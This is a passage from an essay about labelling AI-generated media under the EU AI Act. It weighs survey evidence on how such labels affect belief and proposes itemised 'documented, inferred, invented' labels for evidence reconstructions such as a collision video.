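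| Manipulated | First | -0.27 |
| Edited or altered, and could mislead | Second | -0.28 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead | Second | -0.34 |

All the labels reduced belief, but the plain "AI-generated" label reduced it only slightly. If belief ratings follow a bell curve, its effect of 0.14 standard deviations would move the average viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile, and the strongest label would move them to about the 37th. Adding a warning to a process label therefore seems worthwhile, although the two together did no more than would be expected from their separate effects. Plain AI labels also had little effect on whether people said they would share a post.

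Every image in these experiments was misleading, so a larger drop in belief was always better, which would not be true for an honest reconstruction. The label "manipulated" reduced belief about twice as much as "AI-generated", but an engineer whose reconstruction follows the evidence would reasonably object to it. In research that *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reviews, people took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to deceive them, whereas they associated "AI-generated" only with the use of AI. The neutral wording is therefore fairer to honest makers, but it does less to reduce belief in images meant to deceive.

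A label saying the collision video "could mislead" would be more accurate, but viewers would still have to guess which part might mislead them.

### Whether a small benefit is enough

Defenders of the rule can reply that a label is useful even if it doesn't correct every false impression. The European Commission describes the aim as reducing the risks of deception. A mild effect on belief may add up to a large one across millions of viewers, and a label costs almost nothing to add. Without labels, people who want to be careful would have to guess whether content is a deepfake. Labels also give journalists, courts and regulators information they can use, however individual viewers respond.

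This is a good reply to the claim that labels are worthless because they don't work completely. It is less convincing against the side effects, because a rule can help with one kind of post and do harm with another. Suppose people see three false posts with ordinary photographs for every one with an AI image. If labelling raised belief in each photograph post by a third as much as it lowered belief in each AI post, the two effects would cancel out, even before counting any lost belief in true claims. These proportions are invented, and the real ones vary from place to place. But evidence that labels reduce belief in AI fakes isn't enough to show that labelling leaves people better informed overall.

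The reply also works better for deepfakes presented as real recordings than for open reconstructions. Someone watching a fake speech by a politician mostly needs to know that AI made it, but that label adds almost nothing to a reconstruction that everybody already knows to be one.

### Documented, inferred and invented

A label for a reconstruction could tell viewers how well the evidence supports each part of the picture. For the collision video it might read:

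- **Documented:** the skid mark and the point of impact, from police measurements.
- **Inferred:** the speed. The video shows 42 km/h, and the evidence allows 35 to 50.
- **Invented:** both faces, how the pedestrian was walking, the street light, and where the driver was looking.

Article 50 sets a minimum, so a deployer can add all this to the required notice. According to Munch, the code already encourages providers to put more than the required information in a file's metadata, the data stored with the picture. The full list could go there too, but the important items would need to appear on screen, because most people never open metadata.

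Apart from its effect on viewers, the list makes a video easier to check. If the maker lists the driver's gaze as inferred, an opponent can ask what it was inferred from. The label "AI-generated" gives an opponent less to question, because it is true of any generated video, however carelessly it was made.

There are reasonable objections to such a list. Nobody can read three lines during a three-second clip, so the maker would have to show the list beforehand or freeze the picture. A dishonest maker could list an invented detail as documented, and the list's official look would then make the video more persuasive. Even an honest list will leave things out, and viewers might trust whatever it doesn't mention, as they seem to trust unlabelled posts. Treating every unlisted detail as invented would solve most of these problems, if viewers knew the rule.

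Requiring everyone to list the evidence would also be excessive. A satirist or an advertiser who uses AI to fill in a background has no reason to do so. The Commission already separates works that inform from works that are evidently art or fiction, and the requirement could cover only realistic depictions presented as information about particular real events.

Nobody appears to have tested such a label. An experiment could show the collision video with "AI-generated", with "AI-generated, could mislead people" or with the itemised list, and then ask separately about the driver's gaze and the skid mark. A good label would lower belief in the gaze and leave belief in the skid mark unchanged. If the experiment asked only whether people believed the video, a label that made them doubt everything would get the best score.
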